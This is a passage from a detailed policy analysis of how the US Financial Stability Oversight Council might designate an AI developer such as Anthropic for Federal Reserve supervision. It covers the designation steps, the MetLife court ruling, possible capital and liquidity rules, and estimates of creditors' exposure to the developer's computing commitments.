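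The Council then votes on a proposed determination, which requires two thirds of the voting members then serving, or seven votes if all ten seats are full. All the voting members except the insurance expert attended the meeting of 29 September 2026, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). If that seat is vacant, six votes are enough.

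The company receives a written explanation and has 30 days to request a hearing, which the Council must schedule within 30 days of the request. The company has a right to submit written material but can speak only if the Council agrees. The Council must announce its final decision within 60 days after the hearing, and that decision requires another two-thirds vote. These steps can take up to 120 days. They took about three and a half months in 2013 for Prudential, an insurer that requested a hearing.

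After a final vote, the company has 30 days to ask a federal court to overturn the decision. The insurer MetLife did so successfully. If the designation stands, the Council must review it at least once a year. The company can submit evidence of what has changed, and if it contests the designation, the Council must vote and explain any refusal to lift it. Under the proposal, the company would also get an oral hearing every five years.

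The Council doesn't name companies under review, although it will confirm a review that the company has announced. A developer with listed shares would probably have to tell its investors anyway. If the news came out while the developer was trying to borrow, some lenders might see it as a warning.

In an emergency, section 113(f) lets the Council skip the advance notice and hearing by the same two-thirds vote. It must tell the company within 24 hours of doing so. The company then has 10 days to request a hearing, which must take place within 15 days of the request, and the Council must decide within 30 days of the hearing. The developer must still be a nonbank financial company, and one of the two grounds for designation must still apply.

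Emergency designation would do little to make a developer safer, because the Federal Reserve would take far too long to put its rules in place. Its practical use would be to make the developer eligible for receivership under Title II. Officials could in principle designate a developer one week and begin preparing a receivership the next.

### How the guidance has changed

Much of the difficulty of designating a company comes from the Council's guidance, which it has rewritten twice and now proposes to rewrite again. The Council first issued guidance in April 2012 and added procedures in February 2015 (Federal Register, 2023).

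| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 (current) | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Firms, screened by size and debt | Activities | Either, in no fixed order | Activities |
| Cost-benefit analysis | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Likelihood of distress | Vulnerability to distress was part of the analysis | Yes | No | Yes, but distress need not be likely |
| Time to fix problems | No set period | No set period | No set period | 180 days in general |
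| Damage that counts as a threat | "Significant" damage to the economy | "Severe" damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe" damage to the economy |

The 2012 version of the designation guidance would have been the easiest to apply to an AI developer that already met the definition of a financial company. It first selected firms that had at least $50 billion of assets and crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. A large developer that had borrowed to build data centers could have been selected on its assets and debt alone, without a theory of AI risk.

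Under an activities-based approach, the Council first asks existing regulators to deal with a risky practice wherever it occurs. The obvious practice here is lending against AI chips and data centers. Bank regulators and state insurance regulators could require banks and insurers to hold more capital against such loans. The proposal adds a formal step in which the Council asks an agency in writing what it plans to do by a set date. If the reply is inadequate, the Council can publish a recommendation under section 120 of the act. The agency can decline but has to explain why.

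This could protect lenders without anyone having to decide whether the developer is a financial company, which seems a large advantage. But none of those regulators can tell a developer to sign fewer computing contracts. Where an activity has no financial regulator, the proposal suggests that the Council recommend legislation to Congress. The 2019 guidance gave activities outside regulators' authority as an example of the rare case that might justify designation. Starting with activities would therefore delay an AI developer's designation but might not prevent it.

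The cost-benefit analysis is probably the bigger obstacle. Under the proposal, the Council would designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the costs, including costs to economic growth and the company's "ability to innovate". It would have to estimate the cost of rules that the Federal Reserve had not yet written. For a firm that behaves like a bank, the Council could base its estimate on the costs of the rules for bank holding companies with at least $250 billion of assets. No existing rules provide a similar basis for an AI developer. A Council that regarded AI investment as vital to growth could easily end the review at this stage. Withdrawing the proposal would not entirely remove the problem, since the court in MetLife faulted the Council for ignoring costs.

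The likelihood of distress matters only under the first ground. The Council would assume a weak economy and stress across the financial industry, then look at leverage, fragile funding and possible falls in asset values. That assumption helps an official who wants to designate a developer, because the developer's prospects look much worse if investors have stopped funding AI. The Council would use the assessment to judge how much good a designation could do, and would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely.

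The 180-day period comes at the end of Stage 1. The Council would suggest steps that the company or its regulators could take, and would generally expect them to address material risks within that time. A developer might renegotiate its largest contracts or raise more equity. If it did neither and Stage 2 took six months, the whole process could last about 16 months. A review that started in March 2027 would finish around July 2028. A developer that qualified only because of its balance sheet at the end of 2026 would stop being eligible in December 2028.

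Supporters of the proposal have a reasonable point about fairness. If one developer comes under Federal Reserve supervision and its closest rival does not, customers and investors may move for reasons unrelated to safety. But three former Treasury secretaries and a former Federal Reserve chair warned in a letter that the similar 2019 changes would make it impossible to prevent risks from building up in large firms. Representative Joyce Beatty, a Democrat, quoted the letter in a House debate (Congressional Record, 2026). The Council itself lists delay as the proposal's main economic cost. The law firm Debevoise expects the changes to "lengthen and narrow the path to designation" (*Back to the Future*, 2026).

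On 25 March, the Council released the proposal and discussed the growth of AI investment and recent developments in private credit, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that day's meeting. Comments closed on 14 May. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the 15 July meeting describes the Council as still working on the final text, and the published account of the September meeting mentions no vote on it. The Council appears not to have finished by early December 2026, so the 2023 guidance still applies.

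Congress may put part of the proposal into law. The FSOC Improvement Act would bar the Council from voting on a proposed determination until it found that other measures were impracticable or insufficient. Those measures include action by the company's regulator and a written plan from the company. Because an AI developer has no such regulator, the argument would mostly be about the developer's plan. The bill would let the Council waive this requirement in an emergency.

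Section 113 already requires the Council to consult a company's primary regulator and gives the company a hearing. Bill Huizenga, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, therefore overstated the change when he told the House that the Council had not previously consulted companies or their regulators. The bill adds a condition that the Council must meet before it can vote, and a court could later review whether the Council had met it.

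The House passed the bill on 9 February 2026. LegiScan's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Improvement Act of 2025* (2025) records its referral to the Senate Banking Committee two days later and no further action as of early August. Senators Mike Rounds and Gary Peters had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. *Rounds Leads Legislation to Increase Transparency and Accountability for Financial Regulators*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds, describes that bill as a way to write the 2019 guidance into law. The Senate does not appear to have passed either version. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

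### What the Federal Reserve would require

Section 165 of Dodd-Frank requires the Federal Reserve to set rules for a designated company on capital, liquidity, risk management and concentration, and to require a living will. A living will, or resolution plan, explains how the company could go through bankruptcy quickly without wider damage. The Federal Reserve can adapt most of these rules to the company's business, but that takes time. It issued tailored rules for GE Capital, General Electric's lending arm, in July 2015, two years after the designation. It proposed rules for insurers in 2016 but had not completed them when the last insurer lost its designation.

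An AI developer could also dispute how far the supervision extends. Under section 167, the Federal Reserve may order a designated company with other businesses to move its financial activities into a separate holding company. It must do so if it finds this necessary to keep its supervision from reaching the commercial businesses. As under the anti-evasion clause, managing the company's own cash does not count as a financial activity here. A developer that qualified only because of its Treasury bills might therefore have nothing to put in the holding company. The Federal Reserve could instead supervise the whole company, which section 165 seems to allow, but the developer would have a good argument that Congress did not intend bank examiners to oversee its training runs.

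**Capital** is roughly a company's assets minus its debts, and it absorbs losses before creditors do. If the hypothetical developer with $100 billion of assets owes $40 billion, it has $58 billion of capital after a deduction for $2 billion of goodwill. The basic minimums for banks, which Dodd-Frank also sets as a floor for designated companies, would require only about $4 billion.

The developer passes so easily because bank rules look mainly at loans and investments that might lose value, while its danger comes from promises to buy computing. Staff do not appear on the balance sheet, and accounting rules generally treat the cost of developing a model as an expense, so the company's most valuable assets barely affect the calculation.

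The Federal Reserve could write a tougher rule that required capital equal to 8 percent of all spending commitments. Anthropic would then need about $72 billion, but the rule would treat a cancellable contract for 2040 the same as a bill due next month. A developer near its minimum would also have to cut training or raise money, because every dollar it spent on training would reduce its capital. This would give the Federal Reserve a strong, unintended influence over how fast the developer could build new models.

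A **liquidity** rule would fit an AI developer better. The standard for the largest banks requires enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals and other payments in a crisis. An AI developer has no depositors, but it does have to pay for computing. Anthropic's $70.7 billion of commitments for the year after September 2026 come to about $6 billion a month, so a 30-day requirement would hardly affect a company that held $131.7 billion in June. A requirement to cover a full year would tie up more than half of that sum.

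The longer requirement would be expensive, but it would give a failing developer time to find a buyer or cut its spending in an orderly way. As a side effect, a developer required to hold tens of billions of dollars in Treasury bills would be more likely to keep passing the asset test.

**Risk management.** The Federal Reserve requires a board risk committee and regular stress tests, which estimate losses in a bad scenario. A useful test for an AI developer might assume that it cannot raise money for 18 months, that a rival halves its prices, and that the government blocks its best model for several weeks. Examiners could also ask how the company protects its model weights, since a theft could destroy much of the company's value. But they would know far more about credit losses than about AI security, and their authority is to protect the company's soundness and financial stability rather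 than public safety.

**Concentration.** A designated company's credit exposure to any one outside company may not exceed 25 percent of its own capital. For the hypothetical developer, the limit would be $14.5 billion. Deposits count, so if the developer moved $26 billion from Treasury bills into bank accounts to escape the asset test, it would need at least three banks to hold its $31 billion of cash. The limit would do little about the most important concentration, a developer's reliance on one supplier for nearly all its computing. The developer has credit exposure to that supplier only to the extent that it has paid in advance, lent the supplier money or bought its shares.

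**Living wills.** The plan might be the most valuable requirement, even though such plans proved to be of limited use in the bank failures of 2023. It has to describe the company's structure, obligations and major counterparties. For an AI developer, a good plan would also cover:

- which computing suppliers could cut off service after a bankruptcy filing, and how soon
- where copies of the weights are, and who could lawfully buy them
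- how many engineers the company would need to keep its service running, and what it would have to pay them to stay
- which customers could not switch to another model within a few days

A resolution plan can't stop engineers from resigning, and they may be talking to a competitor by the morning after a bankruptcy filing. But writing the plan would at least show whether the company could survive a change of owner, and it would help with continuity as well as financial stability. If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly find a plan not credible and the company fails to fix it, they can impose stricter capital or liquidity rules or restrict its growth. If the company still hasn't fixed the plan two years later, they can order it to sell assets.

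### Four designations, none left

The Council designated GE Capital and AIG in July 2013, Prudential that September and MetLife in December 2014. Bill Foster, the Democrat who sponsored the FSOC Improvement Act, attributed the end of these designations to legal challenges, corporate restructuring and policy changes between administrations, and there is a fairly clear example of each.

In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of GE Capital's lending business and seek to end the designation. By June 2016, when the Council lifted the designation, GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half and relied much less on short-term borrowing. It had also stopped lending to US consumers and no longer owned a US bank. General Electric had other reasons to leave finance, including poor returns, so designation does not fully explain the change. Still, this is the strongest example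 in favor of designation, because a dangerous lender became smaller and safer.

An AI developer could not easily escape designation the way GE Capital did. General Electric could sell its lending arm and go on making jet engines, but a developer needs its computing contracts to make its product. It could lower its commitments by growing more slowly or by having a richer partner take over some contracts. More easily, it could do something GE Capital could not, and spend its Treasury bills on chips, then argue that it is no longer a financial company. In that case, the designation would have led it to hold less cash.

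AIG had also shrunk a great deal since its rescue, and the Council released it in September 2017. Prudential's release in October 2018 is harder to explain by changes at the company, which had grown by then. The Council's members had changed, and they took a more relaxed view of the same kinds of risk. So an AI developer might reasonably wait for the next election instead of restructuring.

The Council has designated no company since. *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by CIGFO, a body of inspectors general from the financial agencies, found that the Council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024. The committee's charter required a meeting every quarter, so it missed about 18. The Council explained that it had not identified any company for designation and that two other committees, which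 met regularly, were watching for risks.

The inspectors general accepted this explanation and suggested that the Council change the charter so that the committee has to meet only when a company is under in-depth review. They drew no conclusion on whether the 2023 guidance was good enough, because the Council was already replacing it. The explanation for the lack of meetings is plausible, since a committee with no cases has little to discuss. But the lack of cases also means that the Council's staff may have little recent practice in building one against an insurer or a lender, let alone an AI developer. The Office of Financial Research, which would have to collect the computing contracts in Stage 2, has had budget and staffing cuts, and Foster has introduced a separate bill to reverse them.

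## Defending a designation in court: the MetLife case

MetLife is the only company that has challenged a designation in court, and it won. An AI developer's lawyers would begin with that ruling. The judge struck down the designation because of gaps in the Council's written reasons and did not decide whether MetLife was dangerous. The case therefore mainly shows what officials should put in writing before they vote.

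### Seventeen months of review, then a lawsuit

The Council told MetLife on 16 July 2013 that it was considering the company for designation. It had already screened MetLife twice without telling the company. By Collyer's account, MetLife's representatives met the Council's staff 12 times over the next year or so and handed over more than 21,000 pages. The Council voted for a proposed determination on 4 September 2014, held a hearing on 3 November, and made the designation final on 18 December by nine votes to one, with its insurance expert dissenting.

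In a 341-page explanation, the Council concluded that MetLife's creditors and counterparties could suffer large losses if the company got into financial trouble, and that it might have to sell assets so fast that markets stopped functioning. The Council also concluded that MetLife's existing regulators could not prevent either outcome, and that winding down such a complicated company would prolong the uncertainty.

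The Council was concerned mainly with MetLife's activities outside ordinary life insurance. Its *Reply Memorandum in Support of Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2015) cites $35 billion of securities backed by funding agreements (an insurer's promises to repay investors with interest), a $30 billion securities lending program, and $48 billion of contracts that guaranteed a return. Many US policyholders could also withdraw their cash, which might drain the company quickly.

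MetLife sued in January 2015. Under section 113, a judge may ask only whether a designation was "arbitrary and capricious". This test is lenient on the agency, because the judge may not substitute her own view and instead checks whether the officials considered the relevant factors and gave a satisfactory explanation. But she looks only at the evidence and reasons the Council had when it voted, so its lawyers can't add better ones later. She must also either dismiss the suit or rescind the designation, so she can't leave it in force while the Council repairs its reasoning.

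On 30 March 2016, Rosemary Collyer, a federal trial judge in Washington, found MetLife eligible for designation but rescinded the designation because of three failures.

### The promise to assess vulnerability

In its 2012 guidance, the Council sorted the statutory factors into six categories. It would use size, interconnectedness and how easily customers could replace the firm to assess how much damage the firm's distress might do. It would use leverage, existing regulation and liquidity risk, which includes relying on short-term money to fund long-term assets, to assess how vulnerable the firm was to distress.

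In its MetLife decision, the Council wrote that all six categories concerned only the effects of distress, and it made no finding on how vulnerable MetLife was to it.

An agency may change its policy, but the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) that it must show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons. The Council could do neither, because it insisted that nothing had changed. At the hearing in February 2016, its lawyer repeated that position, then argued that the Council had in any case explained any change. Judge Collyer replied that the argument came too late and that the passage the lawyer relied on was about the statute, not the guidance. The rule on unexplained changes applies to guidance too, so the document's being called "guidance" did not help the Council.

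The Council also argued that assessing a company's vulnerability to distress was different from estimating the probability of distress, which it had never promised to do. Collyer thought this distinction failed, because the guidance described highly leveraged firms as "more likely to be more vulnerable". The distinction had some merit, since a surveyor can find that a bridge is weak without calculating the chance that it will fall this year. The Council's *Reply Brief for Appellant* (2016) maintained that it had properly analyzed the categories relevant to vulnerability. But the Council had studied MetLife's weak points only as ways for trouble to spread, although the guidance plainly said it would use them to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress.

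This is the most convincing part of the ruling, and the Council could have avoided the problem by acknowledging the change and defending it in a few paragraphs. The current 2023 guidance no longer commits the Council to assessing the likelihood of distress, so omitting that assessment would not repeat the mistake. The Council could repeat it, however, by adopting the 2026 proposal partway through a developer's review and continuing under the old approach.

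### Adding up exposures without estimating losses

Under the 2012 guidance, a firm threatened financial stability only if its distress would impair financial markets badly enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". The Council listed three transmission channels through which a firm's distress could do that damage: exposure (losses to those it owes money), asset liquidation (forced sales that push down prices) and the loss of a critical function or service. The Council relied on the first two to designate MetLife.

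For the exposure channel, the Council mostly added up what MetLife owed. For example, it wrote that the holders of $30.6 billion of funding-agreement securities "could sustain losses" but did not estimate how much they would lose. Judge Collyer listed 16 places where the Council had written that somebody "could sustain" or "could suffer" losses without giving an amount.

MetLife argued that the Council should at least deduct $48.7 billion for collateral, the assets that some creditors could seize and sell if MetLife did not pay. The Council refused, saying that creditors who sold their collateral would drive down prices and hurt other owners of similar assets.

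That can happen, but it doesn't justify ignoring the collateral. Suppose a bank has lent $10 billion against $10 billion of bonds. If the borrower fails and the bank sells the bonds for $9.5 billion, the bank has lost $0.5 billion. Other owners of those bonds may also lose money, but that loss belongs in the asset liquidation channel. The Council's method would count the full $10 billion in the exposure channel and then use the bond sale as evidence in the asset liquidation channel. Collyer objected that collateral might move the danger from one channel to the other, but could not leave it undiminished in both. The Council had not estimated the danger in either channel, and she wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction."

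Collyer added that describing how connected MetLife was and then stopping, as the Council had done, would fit the second ground for designation, which concerns a company's activities rather than its distress. But the Council had relied only on the first ground. It would be risky for officials to use the second ground to designate an AI developer without making the estimates, because Collyer's remark was an aside and the Council has to find a possible threat to financial stability under either ground.

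Judge Collyer's ruling also leaves untested the third channel, the loss of a critical function or service. An official who argued that banks could not operate without one developer's model would be making a kind of case that no court has reviewed.

### Michigan v. EPA and the cost to MetLife

The Council had declined to consider what designation would cost MetLife, saying that Dodd-Frank did not require it to. Collyer held that this was unreasonable under *Michigan v. EPA*, which the Supreme Court had decided in June 2015.

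The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate certain emissions from power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The agency estimated that its regulation would cost $9.6 billion a year, but treated cost as irrelevant to the decision to regulate. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency, reasoning that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good.

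Section 113 does not contain the phrase "appropriate and necessary". The word "appropriate" appears only in the last of the 11 factors, which covers any other "risk-related" factors that the Council deems appropriate. Collyer needed three steps to get from there to a duty to consider cost:

1. "Appropriate" includes cost, as it did in the Clean Air Act.
2. Cost is also "risk-related". The Council's own guidance treated a firm's vulnerability to distress as part of the risk, and MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in new costs could make it weaker. The Council never answered that argument.
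3. The Council could not put off the question until the Federal Reserve had written its rules. It had called cost irrelevant, which is different from saying that it would consider cost later.

The second step is open to doubt. The Council had argued that a company's compliance costs have nothing to do with whether its distress would threaten the financial system. Better Markets (2016), a nonprofit that supports stricter financial regulation, added on appeal that the Council had never "deemed" cost an appropriate factor, and that the choice belonged to the Council. This reading seems closer to the statute's wording. In *Michigan*, "appropriate" was part of the test for regulating at all, whereas in section 113 it describes the Council's freedom to add factors to a list.

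Collyer's second step also relied on guidance that the Council has since replaced. A judge today would have to find a basis for considering a company's vulnerability in the statute itself. MetLife's *Brief for Appellee* (2016) argued that the statute provides one, and the statutory factors do include leverage and reliance on short-term funding, which make a company both more likely to fail and more dangerous if it does. The Council asked for *Chevron* deference in 2015 and could no longer do so, though the word "deems" still suggests that Congress left it some discretion. With the outcome so uncertain, the Council would be taking an unnecessary risk if it left cost out again.

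When the Council estimates the cost of a designation, it should separate the capital a company has to keep from the money it spends on compliance and the business it has to give up. Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) quoted an analyst who thought that escaping designation might free $2.5 billion or more for MetLife to return to shareholders. Shareholders would see that money as a cost of designation, but capital kept in the company can absorb losses, which is the purpose of the rules.

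An AI developer could make a stronger version of MetLife's argument. If capital rules forced it to train fewer models, a rival might overtake it and win its customers, in which case designation would have made the developer more likely to fail.

### How much should a court demand?

Treasury Secretary Jack Lew attacked the ruling, and the Council appealed. According to the *Professors of Administrative Law and Financial Regulation Amicus Brief* (2016), the Council could expect six supporting briefs from outsiders. The supporters included former Federal Reserve chairs Ben Bernanke and Paul Volcker, as well as Christopher Dodd and Barney Frank, after whom the act is named.

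The best argument for the Council's position comes from the wording of section 113, under which the Council asks whether a company's distress "could pose a threat". The Constitutional Accountability Center, which represented current and former members of Congress in the appeal, read this to mean that the Council can designate a company however unlikely its distress is. The Council had told the trial court that it only needed to identify plausible situations in which MetLife's distress would threaten the financial system, even if in others it would not. It also cited testimony by former Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan that a financial crisis has to be unexpected, because traders who expected it would already have acted on that knowledge.

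The events of 2008 support the Council on this point. Reserve Primary, whose trouble started the run on money market funds, lost only a little over 1 percent of its assets on Lehman's debt. An official ranking Lehman's creditors by expected loss would probably have put the fund far down the list. Nobody could have named in advance every fund that investors would abandon. Collyer faulted the Council for not saying which institutions would destabilize markets, or how, but she may have been asking for more than anyone can know.

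An official can still describe such a scenario, including the size of the first loss, the investors likely to leave and the assets the fund would have to sell. Collyer faulted the Council for refusing to make any estimates, and MetLife's lawyers denied that she had demanded "clairvoyance".

In *Brief of Amici Curiae Academic Experts in Financial Regulation*, Macey, Bullard, Byrnes and colleagues (2016) supported MetLife and suggested using value-at-risk models, which estimate the most a portfolio is likely to lose over a set period, excluding a small share of the worst cases. They also suggested applying the Federal Reserve's stress tests to MetLife's counterparties. Stress tests look like the better choice because the worst cases are what the Council worries about. They would work less well for an AI developer's lenders, because many private credit funds do not take part in them.

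These professors also argued that a regulator should ask whether distress is likely before asking what effects it would have. They thought distress at MetLife was unlikely because an insurer can forecast most of its payments and has little reason to fear a run. An AI developer's revenue depends on having one of the best models, and its computing bills fall due even if that revenue drops. It could not make the same argument as MetLife, and would instead cite its cash as evidence that distress is unlikely.

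Adam White, a legal scholar, doubted that courts could properly review such decisions at all. *Too Big for Administrative Law* (White, 2016) argued that Dodd-Frank requires the Council to push the limits of arbitrary-and-capricious review and most likely to exceed them. The Council can single out a company for "systemic risk", a concept economists still dispute, and then has to justify the choice with guesses about worst cases. White recalled that Bernanke told Congress in March 2007 that the damage from subprime mortgages seemed likely to be contained. In 2008, Bernanke could not persuade Sheila Bair, the FDIC chair, that the collapse of the bank Washington Mutual would threaten the system, but soon afterwards he persuaded her that the collapse of another bank, Wachovia, would.

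In White's history, two senior regulators disagreed about a bank that was already failing, so a judge can't expect an exact forecast for a healthy company. But their disagreement is also a reason not to accept a bare statement that a company's failure "could" be disastrous, since that is true of almost any large firm if the scenario is bad enough. A fair standard would let the Council use wide ranges and rough scenarios but require it to state its assumptions, so that a judge can check whether the conclusion follows.

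Lew accused Collyer of imposing requirements that Congress had never enacted. Hal Scott, a law professor, answered in The Washington Times (2016) that the Council had imposed them on itself through its guidance. Scott was right about vulnerability and largely right about the missing loss estimates, but Lew had the stronger argument on cost.

Lew and the Council's lawyers also stressed that the heads of the country's financial regulators had agreed on the designation, and that courts should defer to expert predictions. These arguments would carry less weight if the Council designated an AI developer. Its members know a great deal about how lenders behave after a loss, but they know no more than a judge about whether a hospital could switch to another AI model in a week.

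### An appeal without a ruling

Three appeal judges heard the case on 24 October 2016 and seemed sympathetic to the Council, according to American Banker's *FSOC gives up effort to designate MetLife as SIFI*. (SIFI, short for "systemically important financial institution", is an informal name for a designated company.) Two weeks later Donald Trump won the presidential election, and the Council's leadership then changed. In August 2017, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the court put the appeal on hold indefinitely at MetLife's request.

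On 18 January 2018 the Financial Stability Oversight Council and MetLife filed a *Joint Stipulated Motion to Voluntarily Dismiss Appeal* (2018). Five days later the court dismissed the appeal from Collyer's decision without giving an opinion, so no appeal court has ruled on whether she was right. Steven Mnuchin, the new Treasury Secretary, said in the U.S. Treasury's *Secretary Mnuchin Statement on the MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* that most of the Council's voting members had recommended the settlement. His department had already proposed that the Council assess a company's likelihood of distress and weigh the costs of designation against its benefits. Both proposals became part of the 2019 guidance.

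On 1 August 2017, the same appeal court overturned an order by Collyer about sealed documents. The opinion has the same case name, so it is easy to mistake for a ruling on the appeal over MetLife's designation. Better Markets had asked to see the confidential parts of the court file, which included more than 1,900 pages of evidence. Collyer had refused, reading Dodd-Frank's confidentiality clause as an absolute bar. The appeal judges told her to weigh the public's interest in access against the reasons for secrecy.

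Judge Collyer reconsidered in September 2018 and again refused to unseal the records, leaving about 2,300 pages wholly sealed. She wrote that her 2016 ruling had rested on administrative procedure, not on the financial substance of the arguments. If an AI developer sued over its designation, its computing contracts and security arrangements could also end up in a court file. The developer would have good arguments for keeping them secret, but the court might not accept them.

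MetLife had also agreed to join the Council in asking Collyer to vacate the part of her 2016 opinion on cost. MetLife had won the case and had no obvious reason to want this, so it probably agreed as part of the settlement. Collyer denied the request, so her ruling on cost still stands, along with the rest of the opinion.

The opinion does not bind other judges, and a designated company can sue either in Washington, D.C., or in the district where it has its home office. A developer based in San Francisco could therefore choose between the court where Collyer ruled for MetLife and its home district court, which has not ruled on a designation.

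People disagreed about how much damage the ruling did. Karen Shaw Petrou, a financial policy analyst, said in American Banker's *Damning ruling against FSOC could cripple council* that Collyer's account of the process undermined the credibility of the whole framework. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2016) thought the legal effect might be fairly narrow, because the Council could still designate a company if it did so properly next time. The firm's reading is closer to what Collyer wrote, but the Council has never tried to designate another company.

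### What the Council would have to write down

The Council would have little room for error in a second attempt. If it designated a developer in July 2028, the developer sued within 30 days, and the case moved at the pace of MetLife's, the court would rule in the autumn of 2029. If the Council lost, it would have to start over, and the developer's 2026 balance sheet would no longer count.

The next company would also raise again the arguments that Collyer did not need to decide. MetLife said the Council had denied it access to the full record, introduced new evidence in the final decision, and let the same staff investigate the company and help judge it. It also said the Council had not seriously considered alternatives to designation.

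To survive the objections that succeeded in 2016, and to prepare for the ones left over, the Council would need to do the following before its final vote:

1. Identify the guidance it is applying, and admit and justify every departure from it. If the guidance changes during the review, the Council has to redo the affected parts of the analysis or explain why it need not.
2. State which ground for designation it relies on. If it uses both, each needs its own reasoning.
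3. Assess how likely the developer is to reach material financial distress, even if the guidance does not require it. This should deal squarely with the developer's cash, and the Council can add that it would reach the same decision without the finding.
4. Estimate what the main creditors would lose after collateral and other recoveries, and compare the losses with each creditor's capital. If the collateral is AI chips, the estimate should use the price they would fetch when other AI companies are cutting back too.
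5. Keep the channels separate. A lender's own loss counts as exposure, and the fall in prices when it sells the collateral counts as asset liquidation.
6. Explain how those losses would lead to the level of economic damage that the guidance requires, with a range of scenarios and the assumptions behind each.
7. Estimate the cost of designation, including the chance that slower training would weaken the developer. The Council would have to cost a lenient and a strict version of the Federal Reserve's unwritten rules, then explain why the benefits justify the expense.
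8. Get evidence on the AI business from people who know it, especially on how quickly customers could switch models and what the developer's technology would be worth to a buyer.
9. Show the developer the evidence against it while it can still reply, answer its main arguments in writing, and say why action by existing regulators or changes by the company would not be enough.

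## Estimating the damage an AI developer's failure would do

The Council lost the MetLife case partly because it added up what the company owed without estimating what its creditors would lose. It would have to make that estimate for an AI developer. Anthropic's listing documents and the central bank reports of November 2026 allow a rough estimate. They suggest that Anthropic's largest suppliers could absorb its failure. The more worrying losses would fall on funds and insurers that have lent to build data centers for AI developers, but the published figures for that lending cover the whole industry rather than any one developer.

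### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic's roughly $900 billion of commitments are mostly future purchases. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, identifies contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft that require Anthropic to spend at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the computing. Other contracts are easier to leave, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Anthropic has also arranged some borrowing. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for chip rent.

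| Counterparty | Amount ($ billion) | What it is | How Anthropic could get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 121.3 | Minimum spending to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | 110.0 | Minimum spending to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | Minimum spending to mid-2033 | Breach, or capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
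| SpaceXAI | Up to 120.5 | Computing into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Broadcom | Up to 42 | Notes that replace rent payments | None: each note is a debt |
| Amazon | 6.2 | Interest-free loans | None: these are debts |

The gross figure is badly misleading for SpaceXAI. Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once Anthropic has all the capacity, but after the first quarter of 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. From then on, SpaceXAI can count on only about $9 billion of future payments.

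Even a firm minimum is different from a loan. If Anthropic went bankrupt, it could reject the Amazon contract. Amazon would then have a claim for damages, but it would also have its data centers back. Amazon's minimum averages $11 billion a year for ten years. Suppose Anthropic failed at the start, and Amazon needed a year to find new customers, who then paid 80 percent of the old price. Amazon would lose $11 billion in the first year and $2.2 billion in each of the next nine. Before any payment from the bankruptcy, its loss would be about $31 billion, less than a third of the total minimum. The loss would be smaller if Amazon had not yet built some of the capacity.

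Data-center landlords are in a weaker position. By 30 June Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases, for chips as well as buildings, that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). For buildings, the Bankruptcy Code limits a landlord's claim for future rent to one year's rent or the rent for 15 percent of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to three years' rent. A landlord with 20 years left on a lease could claim three years' rent, even if the building stood empty for five.

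Anthropic has little ordinary debt. Amazon can recover some of its $6.2 billion in loans by paying Anthropic less under their other contracts, so those loans are safer than they look. Anthropic also has an unused $14.8 billion credit line, which it would probably draw in full if it got into trouble. Its convertible notes, which holders can exchange for shares, caused most of an $80 billion accounting loss in the first half of 2026. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards them as already converted in practice, so their holders would lose money as shareholders rather than as lenders.

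Anthropic does not appear close to failure. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what it had to pay over the next 12 months. The Council would have to estimate the losses from a failure at some later date, when the company had spent much of that money and its revenue had fallen.

Revenue could fall quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Google and Amazon have together offered up to $35 billion in further financing, but Google can delay its money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon's depends on milestones for computing capacity. If Anthropic's sales collapsed, it might get very little of this financing.

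### Who lent against those promises

A landlord that has Anthropic as a tenant can use the lease to borrow money for construction. If Anthropic stops paying rent, the landlord may stop paying its lenders, who do not appear in Anthropic's accounts.

The Federal Reserve first examined this kind of financing closely in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Fed counted more than $1 trillion of leases that seven large technology companies had signed but not started. The Fed also counted more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which buyers pay whether or not they use what they ordered.

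The seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, none of which is an AI developer in the sense used here. Adding their $3 trillion to Anthropic's $900 billion could count the same data center twice, if Google rents it and sells the computing to Anthropic. The Federal Reserve also cautioned that the $3 trillion is "not directly comparable" with debt, because it is the most the companies might have to pay and is not discounted for payments many years away.

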